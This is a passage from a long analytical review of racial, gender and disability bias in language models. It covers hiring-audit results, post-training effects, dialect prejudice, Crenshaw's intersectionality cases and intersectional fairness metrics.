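
The employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, whereas the models selected Black candidates 9% more often. Employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses, while the models selected them only 6% less often. Employers slightly favored women, and the models favored them more.

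The size of the contrast depends on the benchmark. A large experiment with Fortune 500 companies found a ratio of only about −0.09 for Black applicants, and one on disability found about −0.30. The experiments also differ in design, since employers can invite both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose one. The models were also told each applicant's race explicitly, while employers usually see only a name that suggests it. But a model's preference may be easier to reproduce at scale. The advantage for women appeared in every instruct model in the study, whereas human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of companies.

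### The safety data behind OLMo 3

OLMo 3 was the only model family in the hiring study with fully open training data, so Wang and colleagues searched that data for an explanation of the disability penalty. Its instruction-tuning set has about 2.15 million examples, of which 110,295, or 5%, concern safety. They used language models to classify each safety example by whether it mentioned gender, race or disability, whether it dealt with how people in the group are perceived or treated, and whether it argued for their equality. People who checked samples of these labels agreed with at least 98% of them.

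Disability appeared in 4.6% of the safety examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider in examples about how people are treated, where disability was 22% less common than gender and 33% less common than race. In examples with arguments for equality, it was 34% less common than gender and 40% less common than race.

In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the researchers also changed one label on one CV, for instance from "not disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. Post-training had changed the labels' effects very little in the early layers. By the final layer, it had shifted the race label's effect by +0.440, the gender label's by +0.267 and the disability label's by −0.083. Disability also had the lowest average shift across layers in a smaller OLMo 3 model and in the 72-billion-parameter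 Qwen2.5.

These measurements are consistent with the models' decisions, but they do not establish that the data caused those decisions. A shortage of examples about disability could explain why disabled candidates gained less than Black candidates, but not why their position worsened. The researchers did not retrain a model with more such examples or analyse the data for preference training and reinforcement learning. The same comparison included Llama and Qwen models, but the composition of their post-training data is unknown.

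### Female characters at each stage of post-training

The OLMo 3 experiment by Gadhia and colleagues shows at which training stage a model's behaviour changes. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write 9,600 short stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Another model then inferred each character's gender from names, pronouns and other clues. The table gives the odds that the character was female, relative to the base model.

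| Stage | Odds of a female character (base = 1) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 |

The odds rose at every stage, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that only the first increase is clear. Part of that increase could come from the wording of the prompts, since the base model received the opening of a text to continue and the later versions received an instruction. The three later versions received the same prompt, so wording cannot explain any differences between them.

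Tripling the odds that a character is female does not remove occupational stereotypes. With an odds ratio of 3.14, an occupation in which 10% of characters were female would rise to 26%, and one with 90% would rise to 97%. In the separate results for each occupation, characters in male-dominated jobs such as carpenter and mechanic were still the least likely to be women. The regression could not test whether stereotypes had weakened, because it estimated a single set of differences between occupations for all four versions.

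The 7.7% surplus of female words in the instruction-tuning data is too small to explain the first increase. Neither Gadhia and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues examined the data for the later stages.

The base model of the older OLMo 7B wrote about too few women and the final version wrote about too many, which would fit an over-correction by developers trying to counter stereotypes about women. In OLMo 3, however, the base model already gave most occupations a larger share of women than the US workforce has, so post-training moved it further from the real figures. Neither study has evidence of what the developers intended. The growing disability penalty also shows that post-training does not push models in favour of every disadvantaged group.

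When the prompt stated the character's gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, but after post-training they were less varied. Post-training also made the stories less positive in tone, especially those about men. These differences largely disappeared or reversed when the model chose the gender itself, which suggests that post-training can affect how a model responds to an explicit label.

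### How small imbalances in the data can grow

A small imbalance in post-training data can have a disproportionate effect. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with US survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 11 sets of answers. The share of answers reflecting one group's views rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 points.

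The models amplified the imbalance on reworded versions of the training questions. For example, if 70% of the training answers matched the Democratic majority, the model's answers typically did so on more than 70% of the questions where they matched either group. The models leaned in the same direction, but less strongly, on questions the training had not covered. Instruction tuning and preference training amplified imbalances more than reinforcement learning did.

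These results weaken the argument that a 7.7% surplus of female words is too small to matter, but they do not explain how data that mostly associate occupations with men could produce more female workers. They are also flawed. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the models' apparent political lean usually reversed too, so the models had partly learned to choose certain option numbers, not just certain opinions.

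The same study tested whether further training could remove a preference. A second round of instruction tuning on a roughly balanced set brought even strongly partisan models back to the middle. Preference training on a balanced set left them close to where they had started, and restored balance only when a clear majority of the answers opposed their existing preference. Whether post-training removes an existing bias therefore depends on the method as well as the data.

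### Open and dialect-triggered prejudice

In an influential earlier study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argued that post-training hides racism without removing it. They tested 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models texts in African American Language (AAL) or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They also asked the models directly about African Americans.

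The older models associated AAL most strongly with adjectives such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three were among the five traits that Americans linked most strongly with African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the question named the group, the models' answers were much more positive. The contrast was greatest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback. Their strongest associations were all positive when the question mentioned African Americans and all negative when the text was in AAL.

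The models' decisions showed the same prejudice. They matched AAL speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty more often for defendants whose statements were in AAL. Tests with Appalachian English and with texts containing random errors suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice. The contrast between the older and newer models only weakly supports this, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ from the others in size and training text. Mire and colleagues found that reward models judge AAL less accurately, which is one plausible mechanism. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) likewise suggests that post-training may suppress reactions to explicit labels but not to dialect.

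Later experiments confirm the dialect prejudice but not the contrast. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) compared tweets that expressed the same intention in AAL and in Standard American English. Models associated the AAL versions with racial stereotypes, and more strongly when given both versions together. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, as it did in the study of German dialects. Training models to treat the two versions alike reduced the average gap for some traits when tweets were presented one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons.

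### Which explanations fit the conflict

Model size does not explain why post-training changed hiring decisions but not sentence preferences. Although the patching experiments used much smaller models, the two sets of results include models of similar sizes. Yahia and colleagues found stable sentence preferences in models with up to 13 billion parameters, while Gadhia and colleagues found a clear change in a model with 7 billion. In the hiring study, even the instruct models with 3 billion parameters favoured women, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had the largest disability effect. Size may still influence how strong the effects are.

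The difference between the tests explains this better. Liu and colleagues ran three kinds of test on the same models before and after opinion training. DiscrimEval, whose results are in the third column, measures how much a person's age, gender and race affect a model's yes-or-no decisions about them. In each cell, the first number is for the base model and the second is the average for the trained versions that answered without reasoning first.

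| Model | CrowS-Pairs (50 = no preference) | BBQ, ambiguous (0 = no bias) | DiscrimEval, group stated (0 = no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 63.5 | 0.109 → 0.153 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7 → 50.8 | 0.246 → 0.181 | 0.071 → 0.052 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.6 → 65.9 | 0.178 → 0.179 | 0.033 → 0.037 |

For Llama, bias fell on the sentence test, rose on the question test and stayed the same on the decision test, DiscrimEval. The mix of training answers also affected DiscrimEval results much more than results on the other two tests. Commercial assistants receive broader training, so the sizes of the changes may differ for them, but the results show that one test cannot substitute for another.

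Cross-model patching showed that a model's internal representation of a group survives post-training. The hiring study found that post-training changed the effect of a group label mainly in the later layers, as the model approached its decision. A model can therefore keep the same associations but learn to use them differently when choosing between people.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise shown in texts that models wrote for prompts naming a demographic group and an occupation. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores and changed how they varied between occupations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of demographic groups.

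The idea that post-training corrects models' reactions to visible group labels explains only part of the evidence. It fits the contrast Hofmann and colleagues found between questions about African Americans and texts in AAL, and the experiment in which models treated people less favourably when the models had to infer race and gender from a puzzle. But StereoSet's sentences name groups openly, and post-training left those stereotypes almost unchanged. A disability label lowered a candidate's chances in the hiring study, and a dialect label increased bias in two other studies. Any such correction must therefore depend on both the group and the task, and it seems to work best when a model makes an explicit judgement about someone's race or gender.

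## What counts as compound disadvantage

Separate estimates of how a model treats women, Black people and disabled people do not show how it treats a disabled Black woman. American courts faced the same problem in employment cases of the 1970s and 1980s. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used three of those cases to illustrate intersectionality.

### Black women at General Motors

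In DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, five Black women sued the carmaker over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. Until May 1970, the company kept women out of most assembly-line work, citing state laws that limited women's hours. Some women worked in the cushion room, where the plant made car seats, but none of them were Black.

*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the appeal ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, gives the hiring and layoff figures. Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, starting with the most recent hires. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman in production. The layoff rule mentioned neither race nor sex, but nearly all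 of these women had started within the past year.

In the first ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri decided against the women. It would consider a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim, after recommending that the plaintiffs join another race discrimination case against the company. Crenshaw concluded that the court had defined sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so neither definition covered discrimination against Black women alone.

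The appeals court did not fully accept this reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court decisions, and reversed the rest.

Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70% of first-level supervisory jobs at Hughes Helicopters, and Black women never held more than 2.2%. In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, the court would not let a Black woman represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She therefore could not use the company's overall figures on women, and there were too few Black women to prove her case from their figures alone. White men's claims of reverse discrimination usually combine race and sex too, but Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected one for that reason.

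Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident can involve cars from one direction or several. A Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women or Black men, or the combined effects of both. She may also face discrimination specifically as a Black woman, which Crenshaw described as "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

Belonging to several disadvantaged groups can also make people less visible. Social psychologists use the term intersectional invisibility for the hypothesis that people picture a typical woman as white and a typical Black person as a man, so they overlook Black women. Overlooked people struggle to be heard and remembered, but they may escape some of the hostility aimed at more typical members of their groups. A language model with this pattern might portray Black women as criminals less often than Black men, but leave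 Black women out of stories about doctors. The hypothesis therefore does not predict that people in several disadvantaged groups always fare worst.

### Three different claims

"Compound disadvantage" can mean that an intersectional group fares worst, that its separate disadvantages add up, or that its disadvantage is greater than expected from the separate effects. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

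Suppose a model shortlists 50% of white men, 40% of white women and 40% of Black men from a pool of equally qualified applicants. Being a woman costs a white applicant 10 percentage points, and being Black costs a man 10 points. If the two penalties add up, the model will shortlist 30% of Black women. The interaction effect is the difference between their actual rate and this prediction:

$$I=r_{BW}-(r_{WW}+r_{BM}-r_{WM}),$$

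where $r$ is a selection rate and the subscripts stand for Black women, white women, Black men and white men.

| Black women's actual rate | Do they fare worst? | Interaction effect (points) | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | −10 | Larger than the sum |
| 30% | Yes | 0 | Equal to the sum |
| 36% | Yes | +6 | Smaller than the sum |
| 45% | No | +15 | Smaller than either single penalty |

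A researcher needs all four rates to tell these cases apart. Comparing Black women only with white men shows how large the whole gap is but not how it arises.

A negative interaction effect does not always mean that a group is worse off than others. The instruct models in the hiring study described earlier favoured both women and Black candidates. Suppose such a model shortlists 40% of white men and 45% each of white women and Black men. Adding the two 5-point advantages gives a predicted rate of 50% for Black women. If their actual rate is 46%, they do 4 points worse than predicted but still better than the other three groups.

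The interaction effect also equals the gender gap among Black people minus the gender gap among white people, which is the same as the racial gap among women minus the racial gap among men. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, give examples from conventional prediction models rather than language models. They trained a model on data from COMPAS, a US tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Overall, its errors were about equally large for white people and others, but among women they differed by race. In data on Americans' incomes, the racial gap in errors was smaller among women than among men.

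In the most extreme case, neither attribute has any effect alone. For example, a model might shortlist 50% of white men, white women and Black men but 30% of Black women. Changing only the race or only the gender on a white man's CV would then make no difference, but changing both would lower his chances by 20 percentage points. This is hidden intersectional bias, a change in output that appears only when two attributes change together.

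### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Whether the combined disadvantage matches or exceeds the prediction depends on how the researcher combines the separate effects. Suppose the rates are 50% for white men, 40% for white women, 40% for Black men and 32% for Black women. The table compares four common ways of predicting the rate for Black women from the other three.

| Scale | Calculation | Predicted rate for Black women | Actual rate compared with prediction |
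|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 + 40 − 50 | 30% | 2 points better |
| Ratios of selection rates | 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 32% | The same |
| Odds of selection | 1 × 0.667 × 0.667 = 0.444 | 30.8% | 1.2 points better |
| Ratios of rejection rates | 50 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 72% rejected | 28% | 4 points better |

Black women fare worst on every scale. Their combined penalty is smaller than the sum of the separate penalties in percentage points, but there is no interaction in ratios of selection rates. The log discrimination ratio also shows no interaction, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Each single disadvantage is ln 0.8, or −0.22, and the combined one is ln 0.64, or −0.45.

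The scales can even lead to opposite conclusions. If the model shortlisted 31% of Black women instead of 32%, their rate would be 1 percentage point higher than addition predicts but about 3% lower than the ratios predict. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the results could report either that race and gender worsen each other's effects or that they partly offset each other.

Some interactions do not depend on the scale. If women do better than men among white applicants but worse among Black applicants, the gender gap changes direction on every scale where a higher rate counts as better. Hidden intersectional bias, where the gender gap is zero in one racial group but not in the other, also appears on every such scale.

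In other cases, the choice should depend on the study's purpose. Percentage points translate directly into numbers of people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the model would shortlist 320 Black women, 20 more than addition predicts. Ratios are more useful for comparing jobs with very different selection rates, and US discrimination law also uses them. An interaction of zero in a regression on the logarithm of the odds, such as the one in the hiring study, does not mean an interaction of zero in percentage points.

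The size of an interaction effect also depends on the baseline. The formula for $I$ compares every group with white men. Some analyses instead predict a group's rate from the averages for its race and gender. When all four groups are equally large, the interaction effect under this method has the same sign but is a quarter of the size. With the rates in the table, the effect would be +0.5 points instead of +2.

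### When single-axis checks find nothing

Checking one axis at a time can hide a very large difference. Suppose four groups of equal size apply for a job and a model shortlists them at the following rates.

| | Men (%) | Women (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Black | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

White women and Black men are more than twice as likely to make the shortlist as Black women and white men. An auditor who compared men with women, and then Black with white applicants, would find identical shortlisting rates in both comparisons.

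*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Its example is a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. The pattern can also arise by accident, although the name suggests intent. In experiments on real data, ordinary machine learning methods produced similar violations.

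Single-axis averages can also show the wrong group as disadvantaged. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* with made-up university admissions figures, adapted from a real comparison of kidney stone treatments.

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
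| Overall | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because three-quarters of its applicants belong to race 2, which has lower rates for both genders. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Audits with matched CVs avoid it by giving every combination of race and gender the same number of applicants. Equal group sizes don't prevent the cancellation in the first table, though, since all four groups there were equally large.

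Small gaps can also combine into a large one without any reversal or cancellation. Under a US guideline known as the 80% rule, a selection rate below 80% of an advantaged group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Imagined selection rates for four equally large groups could be 50% for white men, 40% for white women, 40% for Black men and 32% for Black women. Women's average rate would then be 36% and men's 45%, so women's rate would be 80% of men's. Black applicants' average rate would also be 80% of white applicants', so neither comparison would fall below the threshold. But Black women's rate would be 64% of white men's.

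### Measures that cover every combination

Kearns and colleagues proposed to check all the groups that an auditor can define from protected attributes, including combinations. For each group $g$, their measure multiplies the group's share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate:

$$P(g)\,\bigl|P(\text{selected})-P(\text{selected}\mid g)\bigr|\le\gamma.$$

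The limit $\gamma$ is the largest value the auditor will accept. In the example with rates of 30% and 70%, each group makes up a quarter of the applicants and its rate is 20 points from the average. Multiplying these gives 0.05. The gap is weighted by group size because rates for small groups are hard to estimate. Kearns and colleagues also restrict which groups count, because otherwise anyone could accuse an imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it misjudged.

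Foulds and colleagues object that the weighting understates harm to minorities. Suppose a model selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the measure is 0.175. If the minority is 1% of the population, the measure falls to about 0.007, although the model still selects only 10% of the minority.

Their alternative, differential fairness, ignores group size. A model is $\varepsilon$-differentially fair if

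$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{P(y\mid s_i)}{P(y\mid s_j)}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every outcome $y$ and every pair of intersectional groups $s_i$ and $s_j$. Auditors usually report the smallest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies this condition. Complete equality gives 0, and the 80% rule corresponds to about 0.22. The selection rates of 50%, 40%, 40% and 32% give ln(50/32), or about 0.45. The rates of 30% and 70% give ln(70/30), or about 0.85, even though a check of race or gender alone would give 0.

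Foulds and colleagues proved that a model which meets the condition for every full combination of attributes also meets it for each attribute alone. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and other groups of women, so it must fall within the range of those rates. In the admissions example, $\varepsilon$ is 1.51 for race and gender combined, 0.87 for race and 0.23 for gender. But a model can be perfectly fair on each attribute alone and still be very unfair to a combination.

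Differential fairness measures the largest gap between any two groups, but not its direction. It would still be 0.45 if white men and Black women swapped rates. It also doesn't show whether there is an interaction effect, because the same example has none when rates are compared as ratios. An auditor needs the separate rates to decide which of the three claims about compound disadvantage is true.

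The measure also treats equal outcomes as the goal. Foulds and colleagues argue that differences in measured merit often result from poverty, racism and other unfair conditions, so a fair system should not simply reproduce them. They also offer a measure of bias amplification for people who consider such differences legitimate. It subtracts the $\varepsilon$ of the data from the $\varepsilon$ of the model's predictions. A classifier trained on US census data had an $\varepsilon$ of 2.12, compared with 1.91 for the data, so it made the existing inequality somewhat worse. The disagreement over merit matters less for counterfactual pairs, because the two applicants in each pair have the same qualifications.

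Auditors can also compare outcomes other than selection rates. According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), later researchers applied the same condition to error rates, such as the share of harmless cases that a classifier wrongly flags. Comparing error rates suits toxicity filters, which harm people mainly by mislabelling what they write.

A model can also treat social groups differently while giving them the same outcome. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender whose model approves two applicants who differ only in social group. The model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and gives more weight to the other's income. These differences do not change the decision here, but they could for applicants with more debt or less income.

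### What subgroup statistics leave out

Many scholars of intersectionality would say that none of these formulas captures compound disadvantage. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 papers on intersectionality and fairness in AI and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to improving fairness metrics across subgroups. One paper joined ethnicity and marital status into a single variable. Of the papers reviewed, 53% discussed power and 57% discussed social context, even though a paper had to address only one of several questions on a subject to count. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample came from a single search and as few as one annotator judged each of 19 papers.

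The review objects that intersectionality was meant to explain how institutions produce inequality, whereas a metric only records the result. At General Motors, a table of layoffs by race and gender would show that Black women lost their jobs, but not why. The causes were the restrictions on women's work, the lack of Black women in the cushion room and the rule that the newest workers were laid off first. The review also criticises fairness definitions based on legal thresholds such as the 80% rule, because Crenshaw had shown how discrimination law could fail Black women.

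The objection applies to audits of language models too. Matched CVs give a Black woman and a white man the same degree and work experience, so the comparison leaves out any earlier discrimination that made these harder for her to get. A model could treat every such pair equally and still shortlist few Black women from a real pool of applicants. Auditors also can't tell from equal scores who chose the job requirements or decided to use the model.

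Measuring gaps is still useful despite these limits, but it is not enough on its own. Crenshaw herself relied on employment figures, and Moore's case became much harder to prove when the court narrowed the statistics she could use. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup fairness outright, and they consider additive methods helpful when they lead to questions about social structures. If a model scores Black women lower than white men with identical CVs, the gap is evidence of unequal treatment even if no one has yet explained its cause.

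## Intersectional patterns found in model outputs

Hiring experiments provide the most detailed evidence on how language models treat people who belong to several groups. Researchers can put any combination of attributes on the same CV, so they can measure every group needed to test for interactions. Their results often contradict the idea that each additional disadvantage makes a candidate worse off. In two large experiments, models treated Black men worse than Black women, and in another, disabled white men came last.

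### Searching for CVs

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other texts. A recruiter can use such a model to find the CVs closest to a job description. The researchers measured closeness as

$$\text{sim}(r,d)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} v_r\cdot v_{d,t},$$

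where $v_r$ is the list of numbers for CV $r$, and $v_{d,t}$ is the list for job description $d$ combined with one of ten wordings of the search instruction. A higher value means a closer match.

The researchers used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations and put a name at the top of each CV. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. The first names came from four sets of 20, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The researchers selected the closest 10% of CVs for each job description, then tested whether one group appeared significantly more often than another. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

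| Groups compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Black men fared worst. Gender mattered much more among Black candidates than among white ones, which suggests that race and gender interact. This fits the hypothesis of intersectional invisibility, under which Black men can face more hostility than Black women.

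The choice of names weakens the finding about race. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in Dolma as the Black men's names. When the names were equally common, the overall result reversed, with models preferring Black names in 14 of 27 tests and white names in 6. The comparisons in the table all used the first set of names, so white men's 27 wins over Black men may partly reflect how common their names are. Frequency cannot easily explain Black women's advantage over Black men, because their names were about equally common.

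When the researchers ignored race, models preferred men's names in 14 tests and women's in only 3. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where women's names won more often in both same-race comparisons. Each comparison drew its top 10% from a different set of CVs, and a count of wins does not reflect the size of each gap, so both could contribute to the conflict. The 27 tests are also not independent, because all three models derive from Mistral 7B and one is a further-trained version of another.

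### Scoring CVs one at a time

In a larger experiment, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the size of the interaction between gender and race. They had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions and added names that suggested a gender and a race. The last column of the table is calculated as if an employer accepted every candidate who scored at least 80, which about 35% did.

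| Group | Average score compared with white men | Chance of acceptance compared with white men (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

Black women scored 0.379 points above white men. If the effects of race and gender simply added up, they would have scored 0.080 points below white men (0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080), so the interaction effect is +0.459 points in their favour. The interaction does not depend on the choice of scale, because a Black name lowered a man's score by 0.303 points but raised a woman's by 0.156.

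An audit of race alone would have missed most of this. Averaged over men and women, the penalty for a Black name was only 0.074 points, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. If the four groups were about equally large, that result implies a standard error of roughly 0.04 for the average penalty and twice that for the interaction. The interaction would then be at least five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

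The pattern also held when An and colleagues added real job advertisements to the prompt, with or without an equal opportunity statement. Black women's advantage over white men exceeded 0.20 points in more than 99% of 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data. The penalty for Black men seemed larger for applicants from Florida, Georgia and Texas than for those from California and New York, but five states are too few to show that politics is the cause.

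VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, describes the later journal version, which added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models favoured women. The summary is inconsistent about Black men, reporting in one passage that "most" of the models penalised them and in another that all five did. It gives detailed figures only for GPT-3.5, so the size of the interaction in the other models is unclear.

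The experiment therefore supports the claim that race and gender interact, but the pattern is not what people usually mean by compound disadvantage. Black women, who belong to two groups that have faced employment discrimination, received the highest scores, while Black men, who belong to only one of those groups, fared worst.

### Disagreement about who comes last

Other CV audits disagree about which single groups models favour. In the experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, models ranked white men below both women and people of colour, although these experiments also used names to signal group membership. This ranking could result from separate race and gender effects added together, or from an interaction between the two.

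*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared how models scored the same CVs with and without names. Some models gave the named CVs lower scores, whatever group the name suggested, and others gave them higher scores. The fast version of Gemini, for example, lowered the score of an underqualified candidate with a Black, Hispanic or white name. The fast version of Claude raised the scores of well-qualified finance and human resources candidates in all three groups. A slower version of ChatGPT raised an underqualified candidate's score only for Black names. A model can therefore appear to favour Black candidates when their CVs are compared with nameless ones, yet treat Black and white candidates the same, so an audit should compare named groups with each other.

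Occupation can also change which group a model favors. Wilson and Caliskan describe an investigation by Bloomberg reporters in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranked Black women first for software engineering jobs in only 11% of tests. For human resources jobs, the models were twice as likely to rank Hispanic women first as they were to rank men first. Retail was the only occupation in which no group was at a disadvantage.

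### Stated gender, race and disability

The hiring study by Wang and colleagues is the clearest test of whether effects add up, because every CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Its instruct models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. To test for interactions, the researchers added a term to their regression for each pair of attributes:

$$b_{gh}\,(g_1h_1-g_2h_2).$$

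Here $g_1h_1$ is 1 if the first candidate belongs to both groups and 0 otherwise, and $g_2h_2$ is defined the same way for the second candidate. For example, if the separate effects of being disabled and being a woman fully explain how a model treats disabled women, the coefficient $b_{gh}$ for that pair is zero. The confidence intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Combination | Interaction in base models | Interaction in instruct models | 95% confidence interval, instruct models |
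|---|---|---|---|
| Female and Black | −0.001 | −0.017 | −0.040 to +0.007 |
| Female and disabled | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.033 to +0.019 |
| Black and disabled | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.036 to +0.014 |

None of the six interactions was statistically significant, though all six estimates were slightly negative. The results support adding the separate penalties together. They rule out large interactions, but not small ones. An interaction of −0.036 for disabled Black candidates would be more than half the disability penalty, which was −0.057 in this version of the regression.

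Based on the coefficients, an average instruct model choosing between a Black woman and a white man with the same qualifications, neither of them disabled, would pick the woman about 55.1% of the time. It would pick a disabled Black woman over the same man about 53.3% of the time, and a disabled white man over him 48.6% of the time, the lowest figure for any group. Disability lowers a Black woman's chances, but the models' preference for women and Black candidates outweighs that effect.

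Two features of the analysis could hide interactions. The regression combines 20 instruct models and 177 occupations, so a positive interaction in one model could cancel a negative one in another. It also has no term for gender, race and disability together, so it could miss an effect specific to disabled Black women. The researchers repeated their main analysis with methods that allow for more complex combinations, and the average effect of each attribute remained, but this check does not estimate a separate effect for any combined group.

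The difference between An and colleagues' result and Wang and colleagues' is too large for a lack of data to explain. Converted into a log discrimination ratio, An and colleagues' acceptance rates for GPT-3.5 imply an interaction of about +0.05 for Black women, while the upper limit of Wang and colleagues' confidence interval is +0.007. The two experiments found different behaviour, but they also used different models, jobs, ways of signalling race and types of decision.

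### Explanations for Indian and American students

A study of education comes closer to the usual picture of compound disadvantage. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B) to explain mathematics and science problems to students with different backgrounds.

The researchers built 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students. All profiles listed the student's gender, income, disability status, location and type of college. The Indian profiles added caste, school board and language of instruction, and the American ones added race and type of school. None included the student's marks or earlier answers. In one task the model chose among five ready-made explanations of differing difficulty, and in the other it wrote its own. The researchers scored the written explanations with three readability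 formulas, which estimate the school grade needed to understand a text, and averaged the results.

In one example, Qwen wrote an explanation about an electrical circuit at grade level 18.66 for a high-income man from a large city who attended one of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most prestigious engineering colleges. For a disabled, low-income student from a rural area and a Scheduled Tribe, an official category of disadvantaged communities, the explanation was at grade level 8.42, and much of it was basic definitions. This pair is an extreme case. The study's main result is a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles.

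Income had the most consistent effect, which was statistically significant in all four models. On problems from India's engineering entrance examination, GPT-4o mini wrote at an average level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. It wrote at 11.33 for American students without a disability and 10.57 for those with one. In contrast, GPT-OSS 20B wrote more complex text for Indian students with a disability than for those without one.

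Caste and race had no significant effect in most conditions, but American students at historically Black colleges received simpler explanations than those at Ivy League universities, by 0.28 standard deviations in GPT-4o mini. The gap for students at community colleges was almost as large, at 0.24, so the model may have reacted more to the college's prestige than to race.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that disadvantages compound "non-additively", meaning that they interact, but much of their evidence is equally compatible with addition. They note that the gap between the extreme profiles is larger than any single attribute would predict. Separate penalties that add up would also produce a larger gap than any one of them. For American students and GPT-4o mini, income made a difference of 0.61 grade levels and disability 0.76, which add up to 1.37 before college, location or other attributes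 are counted.

The researchers also built up profiles step by step and found that the variance of the grade level rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as they added attributes. Addition predicts this too. If two attributes are independent and their effects $A$ and $B$ add up,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A+B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B),$$

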